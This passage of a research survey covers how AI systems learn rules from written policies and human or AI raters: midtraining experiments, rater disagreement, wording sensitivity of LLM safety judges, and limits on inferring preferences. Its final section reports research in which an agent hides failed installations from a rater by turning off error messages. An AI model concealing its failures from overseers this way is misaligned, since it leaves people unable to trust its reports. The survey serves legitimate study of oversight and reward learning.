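Baines and colleagues also tried to reproduce an earlier method, *model spec midtraining*, which uses documents about the principles a model should follow. In one experiment, the documents linked a liking for cream cheese either to affordability or to America, and the demonstrations showed only the liking. If the documents change how a model interprets the demonstrations, the two together should have more effect than the sum of their separate effects. For a trait T, such as favoring affordable products, this means:

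T(both) − T(demonstrations only) − T(documents only) + T(neither) > 0

The researchers calculated this for two traits in six models. Six of the 12 results were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero.

A more practical test measured harmful behavior by agents. Qwen2.5-32B misbehaved in 6 percent of cases after training on documents and good examples. When 2 percent of the examples contradicted the principles, the rate was 31 percent with the documents and 65 percent without them. The documents lowered the rate at every share of contrary examples tested, but with 20 percent contrary examples it still reached 67 percent, the same as before either kind of training.

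Most of these experiments used one training run per condition. The researchers copied public methods and expect AI companies to have more effective ones.

### Applying written rules to new cases

Even a complete policy needs interpretation. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave language models 1,000 conversations, each with three versions of a policy, and asked which rules the chatbot had broken. In the first version, the model can judge each rule separately. The second adds exceptions and conditions. In one conversation about using someone's public posts, the chatbot breaks a rule by not saying that its guidance isn't legal advice. The user's urgent deadline triggers an exception that waives this rule but requires the chatbot to tell the user to stop collecting data until lawyers approve. The chatbot doesn't, so it breaks a different rule instead. The third expresses the policy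 in invented concepts that the model has to learn from the text.

GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models tested, identified exactly which rules were broken in 54.0, 35.3 and 12.9 percent of cases, respectively. This measure is strict because the policies contain about 20 rules on average. A model that judged each rule correctly 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, would get all 20 right in only 54 percent of cases. The decline across the three versions is more informative, since the conversations stayed the same and only the policies became harder to apply.

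Written rules leave some cases unresolved. Anthropic tested models on situations where two principles in a written specification conflict, and found many in which the models behaved differently because the specification gave no clear guidance. A labeled example can show which principle should take priority in such a case, if the labelers agree.

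## Human raters who apply different rules

Raters often disagree, even after reading the same policy. A label is one person's decision, based on particular instructions and information. In the earlier cases, labels were mostly assumed to match the intended constraint, apart from occasional errors. A rater's *labeling rule* is the function that produces their labels. It matches the intended constraint only if the rater understood the task, shares the values behind the constraint, makes no systematic errors and sees everything relevant.

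### Learning each rater's rule

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, estimate a separate labeling rule for each rater. Their method starts with a list of concepts that might matter for safety, such as "mentions a weapon", and uses AI models to mark which concepts each text contains. It then fits a simple model that predicts one rater's labels from these concepts. One version adds up weights, none of which can be negative. The other learns a rule of this form:

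unsafe if (concept A and concept B) or (concept C) or ...

Both versions treat a text as safe unless some concept counts against it. All raters' models use the same concepts, so the researchers can compare two raters by listing the conditions that appear in only one of their models.

The researchers first tried the method on five language models acting as raters. Any two raters disagreed on 10 to 20 percent of the texts in one dataset. The fitted models predicted the raters' labels with 71 to 83 percent accuracy. In a controlled test, the researchers told GPT-4o to treat either weapons or drugs as safe, and the fitted models correctly showed which.

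They then turned to DICES, a dataset of 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot. Each of 123 people labeled every conversation, which makes 43,050 labels, and safety experts provided labels for comparison. The raters were supposed to judge only the chatbot's replies. The fitted models revealed three ways in which some raters departed from the experts:

- They labeled a conversation unsafe because the user wrote something harmful, even though the chatbot responded safely.
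- They objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user.
- They objected when the chatbot asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic.

Groups of raters also differed in what they considered unsafe. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied with kind words about nature and a question about Mount Everest. Millennials were more likely than older raters to call this unsafe. In another, the chatbot recommended tea for a cough. College-educated raters labeled the reply unsafe, while those with a high school education or less labeled it safe. The researchers warn against using such group differences to predict an individual rater's judgment.

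### Three kinds of disagreement

Oesterling and colleagues distinguish mistakes in carrying out the task, unclear policy and differing values. Raters who judged the user's words had misunderstood the task, so they need clearer instructions and their work needs checking. The policy didn't specify whether changing the subject is an adequate response. Training can't fix that until the policy's authors decide what they want. If raters understand the policy and still disagree about what is harmful, clearer wording only tells some of them to label against their own judgment. Someone has to decide whose views should count, and how. (The last two kinds can overlap, because clarifying a vague policy often means choosing between values.)

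Developers usually settle disagreements by majority vote, which treats all three kinds alike. Suppose three raters label three conversations. Rater 1 mistakenly judges the user's request as well as the reply. Rater 2 thinks the policy requires the chatbot to correct false claims. Rater 3 believes chatbots shouldn't give medical advice.

| Conversation | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
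| User asks how to hurt a neighbor, chatbot refuses | unsafe | safe | safe | safe |
| User claims the Earth is flat, chatbot changes the subject | safe | unsafe | safe | safe |
| User has a cough, chatbot recommends tea | safe | safe | unsafe | safe |

Each rater considers a different one of the three conversations unsafe, so the majority allows all three. A learner trained on the majority's labels would therefore learn a rule that no rater holds. Adding more raters of the same three kinds, in equal numbers, wouldn't change the result.

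The vote corrects Rater 1's mistake, but it also hides a question that the policy's writers should answer and settles a dispute about values by majority. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the conditions of underrepresented groups to the majority's rule, so that it also flags what those groups consider harmful. If each rater here stood for a group, the combined rule would forbid all three conversations. No rater applies that rule either, and it would preserve Rater 1's mistake unless someone corrected it first.

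Labels alone don't show which kind of disagreement raters have. Someone who flags the first conversation may have misread the task, or may believe that the chatbot should have called for help instead of just refusing. The researchers acknowledge that their method shows what raters disagree about but not why. A difference between two fitted rules may not even be a real disagreement, since some conditions that appeared in only one group's model were another way to describe conversations on which both groups agreed.

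### AI judges and the wording of a policy

Many developers now use language models as raters to apply a written policy. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested whether such raters respond to a policy's content or to its wording. The raters labeled records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. The researchers restructured the policy's sentences, replaced words with synonyms or moved the exceptions into a section at the start. Three people checked that each new version had the same meaning. In a separate test, the researchers replaced a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks.

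They also ran identical prompts several times to measure noise. The second column of the table shows how often these runs disagreed, and the third shows how many more verdicts changed after an equivalent rewording.

| Judge | Noise | Equivalent rewording, beyond noise | Strict policy replaced by lenient one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
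| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

When the policy became more lenient, 515 of the 516 changed verdicts went from unsafe to safe, so the judges did respond to its content. The table shows that this real policy change had a much larger effect than rewording, although the paper describes the two effects as comparable in strength. Still, an equivalent rewording should have no effect, and moving the exceptions changed 9.1 percent of DeepSeek's verdicts beyond noise. GPT-5.6-sol, the largest judge, showed no effect beyond noise.

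A judge that is stable under one policy may not be stable under another. Rewording the first policy affected GPT-5.4-mini the least of the four smaller judges, but rewording a second policy affected it the most.

Weng and colleagues also compared clear cases with contested ones. One of their datasets has two human labels for each case, one from a strict protocol and one from a lenient one. The two labels differ in about 10 percent of cases, and those cases have no single correct verdict until someone chooses a protocol. They sampled 150 of these contested cases and 150 clear ones.

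Rewording changed verdicts on clear cases about as often as on clear and contested cases together. On clear cases alone, it changed 2.7 percent of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts beyond noise, 3.3 percent of Claude Haiku's and 3.7 percent of DeepSeek's. For both kinds of case together, the figures were 3.2, 3.6 and 3.6 percent.

In one clear case, an agent correctly refused an illegal request. The judge labeled the refusal unsafe every time it was given the original policy, but safe when the policy's exceptions were moved to the front, although none of them applied. The second label was presumably right, but the policy's meaning had not changed. A monitor trained on this judge's labels would learn a rule that depends partly on the order of the policy's text.

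### Separating what people want from how they err

Suppose we could solve all these problems and predict every label a person would ever give. We still couldn't deduce what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person's behavior π as the result of two things:

π = p(R)

The reward function R represents what the person wants. The planner p turns R into behavior π and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only π. For every possible R, some planner produces π, because a planner can return π whatever R is. Behavior alone therefore can't rule out any R.

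For a rater, R is the rule the person believes in, and p is the way they apply it. A rater might label phone numbers written in digits unacceptable and everything else acceptable, including phone numbers spelled out in words. At least four accounts could explain these labels.

| What the rater wants to forbid | How the rater assigns labels |
|---|---|
| Phone numbers in any form | Overlooks numbers spelled out in words |
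| Only phone numbers written in digits | Makes no mistakes |
| Everything except phone numbers written in digits | Always gives the opposite of the intended label |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed habit |

These accounts assign the same label to every possible reply. In the first section, a label on a spelled-out phone number ruled out the rule "no phone numbers written in digits". Here, such a label can't rule it out, because the label may be a mistake.

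When several explanations fit, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and argue in two steps that this preference doesn't help:

1. Any explanation of the behavior contains enough information to compute π. From π, a few more lines of code produce an explanation such as "wants nothing and does π" or "wants only to do π and succeeds". These explanations are therefore almost as short as the shortest possible one.
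2. An explanation that people would find reasonable also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large each bias is. This takes additional information, so it's probably longer.

The first step is proved, assuming a reasonable programming language, but the second is a conjecture. To support it, the paper notes that people from different cultures disagree about what counts as rational, and that even one person's view changes over time. But human behavior is so complicated that the shortest program for it might represent a person's real wants and biases.

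Even if that were true, simplicity couldn't reliably distinguish a person's wants from their opposite. If R and p explain the behavior, so does the assumption that the person wants the opposite of R and always acts against their own wants. Reversing both parts takes very little extra code. An observer can exclude such explanations only by assuming something about people that their behavior doesn't reveal.

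### What modest assumptions restore

The necessary assumptions can be fairly weak. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) assumes that people plan in the same way across similar tasks, and either that they are close to optimal or that we know their goals in some of the tasks.

The researchers tested this in small grid worlds with 12 kinds of simulated people, some of them shortsighted or overconfident. A neural network learned how each of them planned, and the researchers then inferred their goals. They scored each method by the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred goals.

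| Assumption about errors | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Learned, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learned, with some goals known | 89.5% |
| Learned, with neither assumption | 2.6% |
| Fixed: worse actions are less likely | 79.7% |
| Fixed: no errors | 67.0% |

Starting from an optimal planner accounts for nearly all of the difference between the first and third rows. It steers the learner away from concluding that people want the opposite of what they pursue. But most of the simulated people were close to optimal, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when people are far from optimal.

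Knowing people's goals can also help researchers infer their beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of both fields, describes research on professional tennis players. We can assume that a server wants to win the game. Researchers could then work out what servers believed about how each way of serving affects their chance of winning, as long as they placed some restrictions on the form those beliefs could take.

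Developers can check raters using test cases with agreed answers. If a rater accepts a spelled-out phone number but calls it unacceptable once somebody points it out, the first label was probably an oversight. This assumes that the rater's second answer is sincere and carefully considered, which is much easier to accept than assuming that every label is correct.

The pattern of someone's errors can also be informative. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers an observer who watches a person learn from experience. If the observer assumes only that the person's average loss from poor choices shrinks to zero, the observer can identify the best option but not how much better it is. The observer can learn more if the person gradually learns the options' true values and chooses better options more often, according to a known formula.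 How often the person chooses each option then also shows how the options compare, much as raters' comparisons did for harm scores.

A wrong assumption about people's errors can do more harm than the errors themselves. *Human irrationality* (2021), a study of simulated people, found that some kinds of irrationality made goals easier to infer if the observer knew which kind to expect. Assuming the wrong kind reduced accuracy far more than the differences between kinds did. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that a very small error in the model of human behavior can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

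An experiment can sometimes test such an assumption. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies users who learn which options work by trying them. If a tool works 80 percent of the time and a user notices only half of its successes, that user behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose tool works 40 percent of the time, so we can't distinguish the two however many of their choices we observe.

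The observer can test for a strong confirmation bias by making the user's favored option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user will give up on the option, but a biased one will explain the failures away and keep choosing it. This test doesn't detect the user who misses half the successes, because that user perceives failures correctly.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater with the right values and no biases can still give misleading labels if two different behaviors look the same. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that installs software while a person judges its work from a log. The agent can leave error messages on or turn them off. If the installation succeeds, the log is the same either way.

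Suppose the rater scores a log by the average value of the behaviors that could have produced it, weighted by how likely each seems. After seeing a successful installation, the rater thinks there is a 90 percent chance that error messages were on. Two very different sets of values then lead to the same score.

| Rater's values | Success, messages on | Success, messages off | Score for the log |
|---|---|---|---|
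| Turning messages off is bad | 10 | 0 | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 |
| Turning messages off is good | 8 | 18 | 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 18 = 9 |

If the rater's other scores are also the same in both cases, comparing logs cannot show which set of values is right, even if the learner knows exactly what the rater believes. A learner that settled on the second set would teach the agent to turn off error messages.

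Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let G be the true value of each possible course of action, and let B be the matrix that turns these values into the rater's expected value for each log. Unlimited comparisons between logs are consistent with every alternative of the form

G + G′ + c, where B · G′ = 0

Here c is a constant, and G′ is any change in values that changing the rewards for individual states can produce. In the example, G′ is −2 for leaving messages on and +18 for turning them off, and it averages to zero under the rater's beliefs.

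Sometimes the only such change is zero. In the paper's second example, the agent can install a program quietly or produce a long log. A quiet success looks the same to the rater as not trying to install the program. But the value of a course of action is the sum of its states' rewards, and some of these states also occur in courses of action that the rater can tell apart. This is enough to determine all the values up to a constant.

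Standard training ignores the fact that raters can't see everything the agent does. When an installation fails with error messages turned off, the log looks as if the agent never tried. If the rater isn't suspicious enough, the agent gets a better score for hiding the failure than for revealing it.

In four small simulations, Lang and colleagues tested a method that accounts for the rater's beliefs. The method found the best behavior in three of them, while standard training found it in none. The researchers attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback in that case didn't determine the right values. In the fourth simulation, the agent still hid its errors.

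The method also requires knowing what raters believe. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026), a later analysis, found that more comparisons reduced the random error in the learned reward but didn't remove the effect of a fixed error in beliefs.

Raters could tell the two successful installations apart if they saw the agent's full list of commands. Reviewing the full list takes more time, so Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few full reviews with many quicker, partial ones. They also suggest letting raters question the agent, although this helps only if its answers are reliable.

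Without such information, a learner can identify the labeling rule perfectly and still miss the intended constraint. Suppose people want the agent never to turn off error messages, but the rater approves every log that reports a successful installation. A learner with enough labels can identify the rule "acceptable if the log reports success" and predict every future label correctly. It will still allow the agent to turn off error messages, and more labels from the same logs will only reinforce the wrong rule.
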